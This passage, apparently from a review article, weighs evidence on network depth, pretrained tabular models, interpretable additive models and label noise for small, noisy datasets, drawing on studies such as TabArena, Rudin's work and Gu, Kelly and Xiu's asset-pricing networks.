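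Another risk is that developers adjust their designs, knowingly or not, to suit TabArena's 51 public datasets. Developers who train on real tables could also accidentally include a benchmark's datasets. Prior Labs fine-tuned one version of TabPFN-2.5 on 43 real datasets after checking that none were in TabArena.

Still, several facts suggest that bias doesn't explain the pretrained models' lead. Rival companies also rank pretrained models well above tuned trees. Cheng and colleagues had an incentive to favour their own model, but ranked it 11th of 99 entries. TabArena also publishes its code and results, so others can check them. The gap between pretrained models and the rest is more reliable than the exact rank of any one model.

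### Which tables suit which model

Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, searched for practical rules for choosing a model. Such a rule might be that trees suit small tables with many categories. The researchers computed hundreds of characteristics of the 51 TabArena datasets, including the number of rows, the correlations between columns and the share of categories, and tested whether any of them was associated with an advantage for one kind of model.

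After correction for the large number of comparisons, no dataset characteristic passed the tests for networks against trees, and one passed for pretrained models against all others. That characteristic measures whether a few columns are unusually predictable or unpredictable compared with the rest. However, using it to guess the better kind of model for a new dataset worked no better than always choosing the kind that usually wins.

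The one useful rule was that, of two pretrained models, TabICLv2 tends to do better when columns largely repeat one another, and TabPFN-2.6 when each column carries separate information. Herre and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with three informative columns. Adding many unrelated columns harmed TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6, but most of the difference disappeared when they made the added columns near-copies of one another. An analyst with 300 patients and hundreds of unrelated laboratory values might therefore prefer TabPFN-2.6.

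Fifty-one datasets are few for a search through hundreds of characteristics, so the search may have missed real rules. An earlier benchmark had linked the performance gap between networks and trees to dataset size and irregular distributions. Herre and colleagues cite later work that no longer found this link after better testing.

### Photographs and medical images

For images, outside data usually come from large photograph collections such as ImageNet. In transfer learning, an analyst takes a network already trained on these photographs, replaces its output layer and continues training it on the small dataset. Unlike a prior-fitted network, the transferred network adjusts its weights to the small dataset, so it can still overfit.

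In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested transfer learning on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. With the full collections of more than 200,000 images each, starting from ImageNet weights improved accuracy very little over starting from random weights, and much smaller networks did about as well as the large standard ones. When the researchers cut the retinal collection to a few thousand images, transfer clearly helped a large standard network but barely helped the small ones.

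Pretraining helped most when an oversized network was trained on a small dataset, and a small network trained from scratch could close much of the gap with the pretrained one. The useful transferred features were concentrated in the layers closest to the input. Photographs of animals and household objects share simple edges and textures with X-rays, but little else.

These experiments are from 2019 and concern convolutional networks. Photographs are an imperfect match for medical scans, so the prior from pretraining was only partly right.

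### How much of the gain comes from depth

Boosted trees learn only from the small dataset, so when a pretrained network beats them, the result is good evidence that outside data helps, but not that depth does. Isolating the effect of depth requires comparing pretrained networks of different depths.

On the leaderboard, the 12-layer model of Cheng and colleagues scores 50 points higher than TabPFN-3, which has 24 layers in its main part. Cheng and colleagues also retrained TabICLv2 on their improved artificial datasets without changing the network.

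| Rating gain over the original TabICLv2 | Better artificial data alone | With the changes to the network too |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (13 datasets) | 228 | 336 |
| Classification (38 datasets) | 12 | 76 |

For regression, two thirds of the gain came from better training data, while for classification most of the gain came from changes to the network. Those changes were a new encoding for numbers and an additional round of layers near the input. The extra depth may have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

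Gong and colleagues tested how well TabPFN-3 predicts when stopped partway, by fitting a separate output step for each layer. On 72 classification tasks, average accuracy was 82.2% after the third layer and 85.6% after the 24th. About 72% of predictions had settled on their final answer by the tenth layer. The later layers helped most with ambiguous cases, which lie close to examples of several classes. Noisy datasets have many such cases, so the later layers may be more valuable there, unless the outcomes are random.

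*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for TabICLv2. A simple nearest-neighbour rule applied after the first layer of the model's main part, which holds about 95% of the parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.824, compared with 0.864 for the whole model. In TabPFN v2, by contrast, accuracy stayed near chance through most of the layers and then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 in a single layer. Early layers in such a network may do essential work that a simple readout cannot detect.

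In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found that much of the computation in the layers of six pretrained models overlapped. They then trained a network with a single layer that processes its own output repeatedly. This network performed about as well as a six-layer model, using only 20% as many parameters. The test tasks included 34 datasets with at most 500 rows. The benefit of reusing layers agrees with *Less is More*, in which repeating a few layers worked better on puzzles than adding new ones.

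However, the repetition has to be part of the training. When Gong and colleagues replaced the layers of the already trained TabPFN-3 with repeated copies of one of them, its accuracy fell. A pretrained network therefore seems to need many successive steps of computation, but it may not need separate weights for each step.

Extra weights harm these networks less than they harm a network trained from scratch. The developers choose the depth using millions of artificial datasets, so a layer's parameters add little variance when an analyst applies the network to 300 real records. The usual argument against extra layers on small samples therefore mostly doesn't apply, and the main risk is a prior that does not resemble the data.

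## The case for the simplest model that does as well

Many statisticians consider the number of layers a secondary choice when outcomes are noisy. Quite different models often predict about equally well on such data, so the analyst can choose the one that is easiest to fit and check. That may be a network with two hidden units or a model that isn't a neural network.

### Why noise produces ties

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it precisely. Take a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

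L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where L is the share of wrong answers on the training data and f̂ is the model in the class with the lowest share. If the best model is wrong on 25% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set holds every model that is wrong on at most 26%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

Their argument leads from noise to simple models in four steps:

1. Label noise raises the variance of a model's loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a random 20% of the labels flip, its measured error rate rises to 26% and the variance of its loss from 0.09 to 0.19.
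2. A higher variance widens the possible gap between training error and error on new data. The main term in their bound on this gap grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it would grow by about 46%.
3. An analyst who uses cross-validation notices the gap and moves to a simpler class of models or a stronger penalty.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as a class grows. With so many good models in the class, an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

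Semenova and colleagues tested the third step by adding label noise to four real datasets. As the noise increased, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. For the fourth step, they calculated Rashomon ratios for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and the ratios fell as model size increased.

The ratio is limited as evidence because it compares each class with its own best model, so a class of equally poor models has a ratio of 1. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, where cross-validation has to find that the simpler class predicts at least as well. That step also lets the analyst strengthen the penalty instead of shrinking the model, so a ten-layer network with heavy weight decay would fit the argument too. The experiments give good reason to expect that some simple model will do well on noisy data, but they used only trees and linear models, so they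 don't show whether a network should have one layer or five.

### Decisions that affect people's lives

When a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, the simple model is most useful where someone has to justify the prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the columns of a table have clear meanings, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

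The usual alternative is to fit an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the simpler model cannot match the opaque one everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. Three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A judge who reads the rules can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current offence. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this.

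Readable models can also help researchers improve their data. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, Rudin's team worked with dispatchers' typed notes and cable records from as far back as the 19th century. Performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data. Fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

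*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) limits the claim to problems with random outcomes. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so complex networks can excel at recognising it. Rudin writes that on many noisy problems such networks "haven't made a dent", and that they cannot do so.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the pretrained network TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 loan-default datasets. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. TabPFN-3 scored higher on 13 of the 14 datasets, by 0.0148 on average, which means it correctly ranked about 1.5 more of every 100 such pairs. Its relative lead tended to be larger on smaller datasets. A bank might choose the network for that gain, while a court might prefer a model it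 can read.

### Two hidden units for eight measurements

In *Modeling health risks using neural network ensembles*, Smith, Criminisi and colleagues (2024) report an unusually clear tie in performance between networks of different depths. They used a US health survey to predict whether a person has at least one of nine conditions, including diabetes, hypertension and cancer. The eight inputs were sex, ethnicity, height, weight, body fat, and waist, hip and thigh circumference. The parameter counts in the table follow from the layer sizes.

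| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear classifier) | – | 18 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 75.1% |
| 1 | 64 | 706 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 64 and 32 | 2,722 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 2 | 36 | 75.1% |

A network with one hidden layer of two units did as well as a network with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Body mass index, the usual measure of obesity, scored 64.2% on its own.

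The linear classifier's score is suspicious because it fell from 69.3% with one input to 68.8% with eight, although extra measurements should help a linear model when there is plenty of data. A weight penalty or poor training may have lowered its score, in which case the 6.3-point gap overstates what the hidden units add.

The study also provides little evidence about small datasets. With one set of seven inputs, Smith and colleagues had 49,243 people after filling in missing measurements, and they trained on 40% of the data. Every score comes from an ensemble of 16 networks, each fitted to a random half of the training set. Averaging them reduces the variance that would otherwise worsen a larger network's score. The result shows that extra layers didn't help with these inputs, but not how much harm they would do with 300 people.

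### What makes a network readable

A network with eight inputs and two hidden units has 24 numbers, so Smith and colleagues could publish one of theirs as a few equations that fit in a spreadsheet. But the 75.1% came from averaging 16 such networks, which have 384 numbers in total.

A shallow network can be as hard to interpret as a deep one. In a network with 15 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, every unit mixes all 15 inputs, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. To see how blood pressure affects the prediction, a doctor would have to trace it through all 100 units, and the effect would change with the values of the other 14 inputs.

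An additive model solves the problem by keeping the inputs apart:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. An analyst can plot each curve and compare it with what is known about the subject. Unlike a straight line, the curve for age can rise over some ages and level off or fall over others. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the same sum into a probability.

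A neural additive model learns each curve with a separate small network. These networks can have several layers without becoming harder to read, because the analyst looks only at the resulting curve. Readability therefore depends more on which inputs the layers mix, and how many units mix them, than on depth. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) extends this idea to a transformer that keeps a readable effect for each input and predicts about as well as its opaque counterpart.

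A purely additive model cannot represent the effect of a drug that helps only patients under 60, because that effect depends on age. Analysts often add functions of two inputs, which they can plot as maps, but these can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many fitted curves and maps are so irregular that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. Koike's model adds up a small number of smooth bumps, each over at most two inputs.

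On records of 712 Titanic passengers, a version with 15 bumps had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.857 for a standard additive model and 0.855 for logistic regression. The scores varied by about 0.04 between test folds, so the three models are tied. A version with three bumps is easy to follow. One bump raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, and another lowers it for adults in third class.

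### Readable and opaque models on tables

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven inputs, close to the size at issue here. Neither kind of model was consistently better. The researchers who made the comparisons favoured the network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and most of the other verdicts were unclear.

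Additive models had an advantage on datasets of up to 350 rows in older studies that reported AUC, but the advantage was no longer significant after 2017. Most of the variation came from differences between papers, which may reflect how carefully each team tuned its models. The review also provides little evidence about depth, because 70% of the networks with a reported number of hidden layers had one and 7% had three or more.

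Newer comparisons suggest that models tie more often when predicting a category than when predicting a number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested an additive model whose curves can change with the value of another input. It matched or beat boosted trees on six of ten classification datasets but only three of 14 regression datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The methods' scores differed clearly in regression but overlapped heavily in classification. The study included no opaque model, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

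Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) did include opaque models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The main exception is a target that depends on many inputs at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such targets, although they remain competitive on small tables.

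### What extra layers cost

If two networks predict equally well, the deeper one usually needs more computation. For each example, the ten-layer network of Olson and colleagues does about 54 times as much arithmetic as a one-layer network of the same width. This hardly matters for a single training run on a small dataset. With 601 rows and 200 passes through the data, the forward calculations take about 11 billion multiplications for the deep network and 200 million for the shallow one, and a laptop can do either in seconds.

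Allowing more hidden layers multiplies the training runs needed for tuning. Smith and colleagues considered up to three hidden layers and six possible widths, with no layer wider than the one before it. That gives 84 designs, compared with seven if they had stopped at one hidden layer. Training an ensemble of 16 networks for each design takes 1,344 runs instead of 112. Analysts who don't build ensembles still have to repeat runs with different random starting weights, because a single lucky start can make one depth look better than another.

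On small datasets, comparing many designs also makes the choice less reliable. Suppose all the designs are 80% accurate and are tested on 60 held-out cases. If their errors were independent, the top scorer of 84 designs would look about 12 percentage points more accurate than it is, and the top scorer of seven about 7 points more accurate. In practice, designs tested on the same cases make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is smaller, but it still grows with the number of designs.

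Erichson, Brunton and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Neural Networks for Fluid Flow Reconstruction with Limited Sensors*, used two hidden layers, citing "faster training, less tuning, and easier interpretation". Their network worked well, so they saw no need to try deeper ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't show whether a third layer would have helped.

Pretrained networks avoid most of the tuning, and they may not need all their layers. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the full 24-layer TabPFN-3 with a version that used half the layers. On a diabetes dataset, the full model scored 0.842, the half-depth version 0.841, and a boosted-tree model 0.828. The scores varied by more than 0.02 between runs, so all three are effectively tied.

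Simple models are not always quick to train. Billa and colleagues found that methods that search for the smallest possible tree or formula took much longer than standard ones, and they called this an "interpretability tax". Simple models save time later, when people check and use them.

### What a tie can hide

Two models with the same average accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, and each model is wrong on 200 of the 1,000. If the simpler model is wrong on 50 of the patients with the rare condition and the other on 20, choosing the simpler one could do serious harm that the average does not reveal.

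The Rashomon argument itself implies that such disagreement is common. Semenova and colleagues derived an upper limit on how often two models in the set disagree, averaged over all pairs with distinct predictions. With θ at 0.01, the limit is 13% of cases if the best model's error rate is 5%, and 40% if that rate is 25%. In their experiments with small decision trees, adding label noise increased the actual disagreement on most of the 12 datasets.

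*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how a person's predicted risk of reoffending can depend on which of several equally accurate models the analyst happened to choose. An analyst can also search those models for one that discriminates less, so simplicity is only one of the qualities worth looking for.

In the health-risk study, Smith and colleagues trained separate models for people aged 18–39, 40–59 and 60 or over. The AUC was between 67% and 69% in each group, well below the pooled 75.1%. About a third of the youngest group had one of the conditions, compared with 92% of the oldest, so part of the pooled score probably came from body measurements that help to tell older people from younger ones.

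Small datasets make it hard to compare two models on a subgroup. With only a few dozen held-out cases, a subgroup may contain five, which is too few. A readable model at least lets an expert check whether its treatment of the subgroup makes sense.

Defenders of opaque models reply that researchers can now look inside them. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) gave TabPFN v2 artificial datasets with known formulas and found recognisable traces of those formulas in the network's internal values. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) instead makes a pretrained network easier to interpret by basing each prediction explicitly on labelled examples. A doctor could then compare a new patient with the past cases behind the prediction.

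The second approach largely accepts Rudin's point that a model should be readable by design. The first improves on fitting a separate model as an explanation, because it examines the network's own calculations. But finding a known formula in artificial data is much easier than explaining why a network rated a particular patient high-risk when nobody knows the true formula.

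## Whether noise lowers the best depth

The advice to use few layers on noisy data is based on the prediction that noise lowers the best depth. Noise in the outcomes raises a model's variance but not its bias. If each layer adds variance, it adds more when the outcomes are noisier, so the best depth falls.

In an invented example, a network with L hidden layers has a squared bias of 1/L² and a variance of 0.06 × L × σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The table gives their sum and leaves out the irreducible error, which is the same at every depth.

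| Hidden layers | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 3.90 |

The best depth is predicted to fall from three layers to two and then to one as noise increases, but only if variance rises with depth, which depends on the network. In plain fully connected networks, variance rose roughly linearly with depth, though carefully chosen starting weights made the rise slow. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether noise lowers the best depth in practice.

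### Classes that overlap

In *On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity*, Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) separated two reasons a classification problem can be hard. One is structural complexity, where the boundary between the classes is intricate but exact. The other is overlap, where the same inputs can belong to either class, so the outcomes are partly random. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers and, for each depth, kept the best result from layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.

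The structural test had a single input between 0 and 1. Ghosh and colleagues divided this range into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal intervals that alternated between the two classes, and drew about 312 or 5,000 examples. In some versions they also cut one class to as little as a sixteenth of its normal size. The score was the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which is zero if a network misclassifies every example of one class.

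Extra layers helped a good deal. With four intervals, the small sample and classes of similar size, one hidden layer scored at most 0.7, and five layers scored close to 1. Networks of every depth did poorly on 16 or 32 intervals. Part of the advantage came from the limit on width. A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every bend in its output, so with 16 units the output can change sign at most 17 times, but 32 alternating intervals need 31 changes.

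Depth did not make up for missing data either. In the hardest small-sample version, the rarer class averaged less than one example per interval, and no network can learn an interval with no training examples.

The overlap test used 10,000 examples with five inputs each, drawn from two bell-shaped clouds that were moved apart in ten steps. Networks with five layers did about as well as networks with one at every step except the first, where the clouds coincided and there was nothing to learn.

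This test could not have shown a benefit from depth, so it is not evidence that noise cancels one. When two clouds have the same spread, the best boundary between them is flat, and a model with no hidden layers can draw it. Few of the steps were noisy, either. If each step moved one cloud by 1 in all five inputs, and half the cases came from each cloud, the best possible classifier would be wrong on about 13% of cases at the second step, 1.3% at the third and less than 0.1% from the fourth. The test does show that four unnecessary layers did almost no harm with 10,000 examples.

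In a third experiment, which combined the two difficulties, Ghosh and colleagues replaced four alternating intervals with four bell-shaped clusters and widened the clusters in five steps. Scores improved up to three hidden layers and barely changed at four. At five, some scores fell, including those for the narrowest clusters, which had the least noise, so noise is unlikely to have caused the drop.

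Ghosh and colleagues' last experiments used photographs from pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. One or two extra convolutional layers sometimes helped when one class was very rare, but adding more than that often lowered the scores. They attribute the drop to variance and suggest that regularisation might have changed the outcome. The labels in both collections are mostly correct, so this is another case where extra depth lowered scores despite little label noise.

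### Noise added to the outcomes

A cleaner test adds noise only to the training outcomes. *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions* (2022) did this with normally distributed noise of several strengths and measured error against the noise-free function, so noise in the test data could not affect the comparison. It used local targets, which depend on only a few of the inputs, and global targets, which depend on combinations that run across all of them. Depth helped with local targets but not with global ones, and adding noise did not change that.

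This is the most direct evidence that the target matters more than the noise, but it does not quite settle whether noise lowers the best depth. Depth could still help even if the best number of layers fell from five to three.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) compared convolutional networks with two and four layers and a 16-layer residual network on 6,144 pictures of cats, dogs and cars, some with random labels. The networks had between about one and 447 parameters per picture. This is close to the missing experiment on depth and label noise, but the residual network also has shortcut connections and trained for half as many passes through the data as the others, so a difference between the three designs could not be attributed to depth alone.

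The same study identifies a problem with experiments of this kind. When the dataset stays the same size, making more of the labels random leaves fewer examples that follow the rule. With 600 examples and 40% random labels, 360 follow it. If the best depth fell as the share of random labels rose, the smaller number of useful examples could be the reason. Noise added to a numerical outcome does not have this problem, because every example still carries some signal.

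### What memorised noise costs

Many large networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar and colleagues sorted this overfitting into three classes by what happens to the error on new cases as the dataset grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest achievable level, tempered if it settles above that level by an amount that depends on the noise, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or ends up no better than guessing. Mallinar and colleagues found that overfitting in deep networks used in practice is often tempered.

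Copying the label of the nearest training point is a simple example of tempered overfitting. Suppose the inputs determine the true answer but a random 10% of the training labels are wrong. Even with unlimited data, the rule gives the wrong answer for 10% of new cases, because the nearest label is wrong that often. With 30% wrong labels, it fails on 30%. Mallinar and colleagues call the relation between training noise and final error a noise profile.

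*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the three classes in terms of information. Any model that fits every label has to store all the noise, which is about 433 bits for 600 yes-or-no labels with a random fifth flipped. In the benign case, none of the stored noise affects predictions for new inputs, and in the tempered case a fixed fraction of it does. In the catastrophic case, even the average prediction is wrong for some inputs. Because models in all three classes fit the training data perfectly, an analyst can distinguish them only by their predictions on new inputs.

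To choose a depth, it helps to know whether extra layers increase the fraction of memorized noise that affects predictions on new data. The three classes don't answer this because they describe the limit of unlimited data and don't account for depth. Olson and colleagues' simulated circle gives one encouraging result. A ten-layer network fitted every noisy label and still came within about one percentage point of the best possible accuracy, though they did not compare it with a two-layer network there.

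### Which layers absorb wrong labels

Several studies have examined which layers of a network get worse when it trains on wrong labels. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) froze trained image networks and fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of each block of layers, to test how useful that block's features were for a different task. In networks that had memorised wrong labels, only the last block's features had become less useful, except in a test with 80% random labels, which damaged every block.

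Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, reached a similar result with a different method. For each test image, they found the image with the most similar internal description in one network, then checked whether the two also had similar descriptions in a second network. If they usually did, the first network's description held the information in the second's. They applied this method to networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, and to convolutional networks with four hidden stages, trained on all of CIFAR-10.

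Umar and colleagues found that when networks had far more parameters than examples, the last hidden layer held almost the same information whether the labels were clean or partly wrong. The noise affected the final step, which turns that layer into a score for each class. But networks trained on entirely random labels learned hidden features that were worse than random, untrained ones. The study varied only the width of the networks, so it does not show how the pattern changes as layers are added.

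Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues offer an explanation in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026). Training passes corrections backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies them by the slope of its activation function. If the typical slope were 0.5, a correction would shrink about a thousandfold over ten layers. Early layers would barely react to wrong labels, and later layers would do most of the memorising. The argument applies best to older networks. The shrinkage should be much weaker in many modern ones, because ReLU, a common activation function, has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, and shortcut connections pass corrections back unchanged.

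The pattern is useful whatever causes it. Chaudhry and colleagues wanted to find wrong labels in medical images, where they report that radiologists make errors on 3 to 5% of cases in daily work. They used the network's features from just before its final step, not its predictions. They fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class, then flagged an image if its features fitted the other class much better than the class it was labeled as. In one example, further training on the corrected labels cut test errors by 33.8%.

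If wrong labels mostly affect the layers nearest the output, adding layers farther from the output should do little extra harm, and correcting labels or refitting the final step would work better than removing layers. This inference is based on image collections with thousands of examples. A dataset of 300 patients with largely random outcomes may be more like the 80% noise test, in which the noise affected every layer.

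### Faint signals and the training method

Noise in the inputs is a related problem. The theory in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* assumes that every label is correct. Each example has two parts, a signal vector that determines the label and a noise vector of random numbers. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of the noise vector, not a ratio of variances.

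Ignoring constants and logarithms, the critical ratio is about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For 200 examples, it is about 0.07. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of examples needed to stay above the threshold. Below the threshold, ordinary gradient descent reduces the training loss almost to zero by memorising the random parts, but the network is still wrong on at least 24% of new cases. With random label flipping, the error on new cases becomes very small even below the threshold.

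The theorem requires at least about n² inputs per example, where n is the number of examples. With 200 examples, that is 40,000 inputs, which suits images but not tables. The analysis also covers training only one layer. But the researchers saw the same pattern in VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, on part of CIFAR-10. Label flipping's advantage over ordinary training grew as they added more noise to the images.

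The same network failed or succeeded at the same noise level depending on how it was trained, so a finding that, for example, three layers are best at a given noise level may hold only for one training method.

### Three layers for stock returns

Monthly stock returns are the best-documented example of very noisy data. Most of a stock's return next month comes from news that has not happened yet, so even a good model explains well under 1% of the variance.

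In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) studied nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. They used 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its size and recent price trend, and also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight economy-wide variables, such as the Treasury-bill rate. Together with 74 industry indicators, the characteristics and their products gave 920 predictors.

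They first trained the models on 18 years of data, used another 12 to choose settings, and predicted the following year. They repeated this each year with a longer training period, which gave them 30 years of test predictions. Their R² measures the improvement over always predicting a return of zero. Every model's R² would have been about three percentage points higher if measured against each stock's past average, which is a very poor forecast.

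The networks had one to five hidden layers. The first layer had 32 units, and each later layer had half as many as the one before. Gu and colleagues used early stopping, penalized large weights and averaged over several random starts. The table gives R² on the test years, in percent, with the best depth in each row in bold.

| Stocks and horizon | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
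|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, monthly | 0.33 | 0.39 | **0.40** | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Largest 1,000, monthly | 0.49 | 0.62 | **0.70** | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Smallest 1,000, monthly | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| All, annual | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.40 | **3.60** | 2.79 |
| Largest, annual | 2.77 | 4.24 | 4.73 | **4.91** | 4.86 |
| Smallest, annual | 4.37 | 3.72 | **5.17** | 5.01 | 3.58 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the monthly figures that "shallow" learning beats "deep" learning, probably because there is little data and the signal is weak. But their best "shallow" network has three hidden layers. Networks with one hidden layer, which most people would call shallow, had the lowest monthly R² of any depth across all stocks.

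The differences are also too small to rule out chance. Gu and colleagues compared the models' monthly squared errors with a Diebold–Mariano test, whose statistic is significant above about 1.96 in absolute value. It was −0.92 for three layers against five and 0.59 for one layer against three. The largest absolute value for any pair of networks was 1.04, for four layers against five (−1.04). If the gap between three and five layers is real and stays the same size, the statistic would grow with the square root of the test period and reach significance after about 136 years of returns.

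If noise lowered the best depth, the more predictable returns in the table should have a greater best depth. For all stocks together, the best depth rises from three layers for monthly returns to four for annual returns, which are about nine times as predictable. For the smallest stocks, it falls from four to three.

The best depth also varies across other measures. A portfolio that buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells the tenth with the lowest earned the most return per unit of risk when the forecasts came from a network with four layers. Gu and colleagues also tried switching each year to whichever method had done best on the validation years. This meant using three layers in 11 of the 30 years, one layer in seven, boosted trees in six, two layers in five and four layers in one.

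### Two units in the fifth layer

Depth was not the only thing that changed between these networks. From the layer sizes, and leaving aside the few extra parameters of batch normalisation, the networks have these parameter counts:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 29,505 |
| 2 | 32, 16 | 30,017 |
| 3 | 32, 16, 8 | 30,145 |
| 4 | 32, 16, 8, 4 | 30,177 |
| 5 | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 | 30,185 |

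The five-layer network has only 2% more parameters than the one-layer network, because nearly all of them connect the 920 predictors to the first layer. Parameter count therefore can't explain why the fifth layer made predictions worse, but the layer's width might. It has two units, so the network must reduce everything it has learned about a stock to two numbers, and the activation function turns negative values into zero. A fifth layer with 32 units would have been a fairer test of depth.

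Gu and colleagues also ran simulations, in which they knew the true function. They generated returns for 200 stocks over 180 months and trained on the first 60 months. Only a handful of the 200 predictors affected returns, through a squared term, a product and a sign function. Returns were more predictable over longer horizons. The table's second column gives the test R² of a regression that used only the correct terms, and every figure is an average over 100 simulated datasets.

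| Horizon | Right terms known | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 5.40 | 2.59 | **2.91** | 2.68 | 2.51 | 2.20 |
| Quarter | 10.28 | 5.36 | **5.76** | 5.57 | 5.56 | 5.24 |
| Half-year | 12.75 | 6.29 | **6.78** | 6.63 | 6.52 | 6.19 |
| Year | 11.52 | 5.32 | **5.43** | 5.27 | 5.20 | 5.08 |

Two layers did best at every horizon, even though the predictable share of the variance more than doubled between the first row and the third. This is some evidence against the idea that noise determines the best depth, and it comes from data whose true function is known. But the range of noise was narrow, since even the half-year returns were 87% unpredictable, and the deeper networks were again narrower. When the true function was linear, depth made almost no difference, with monthly R² between 4.14% and 4.28% for all five networks.

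### How many independent observations there are

Noise has a much clearer effect on how much data a model needs than on the best depth. Least squares breaks even at about d/R² independent observations, where d is the number of predictors. With 920 predictors and an R² of 0.4%, that is 230,000 observations. If the same predictors explained 20% of the variance, 4,600 would be enough.

Gu and colleagues had data on an average of 6,200 stocks a month for 60 years, or about 4.5 million stock-months, far above the break-even point. Yet least squares with all 920 predictors had an R² of −3.46%, much worse than predicting zero every time. With three well-chosen predictors, its R² was 0.16%.

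This is probably because stocks move together. When the market falls, most stocks fall, so 6,200 returns from the same month carry much less information than 6,200 unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the number of predictors with the number of months, not stock-months. The first training period had only about 214 months for 920 predictors.

The failure of least squares gives a rough estimate of how many independent observations the data contained. If an ideal model would have reached about 0.4%, least squares lost about 3.9 percentage points to estimation error. That loss is roughly the number of predictors divided by the number of independent observations, which implies 920/0.039, or about 24,000 observations. The average training set had over two million stock-months, so it contained only about one independent observation per hundred stock-months. This estimate is crude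 because extreme returns and relationships that change over time also hurt least squares.

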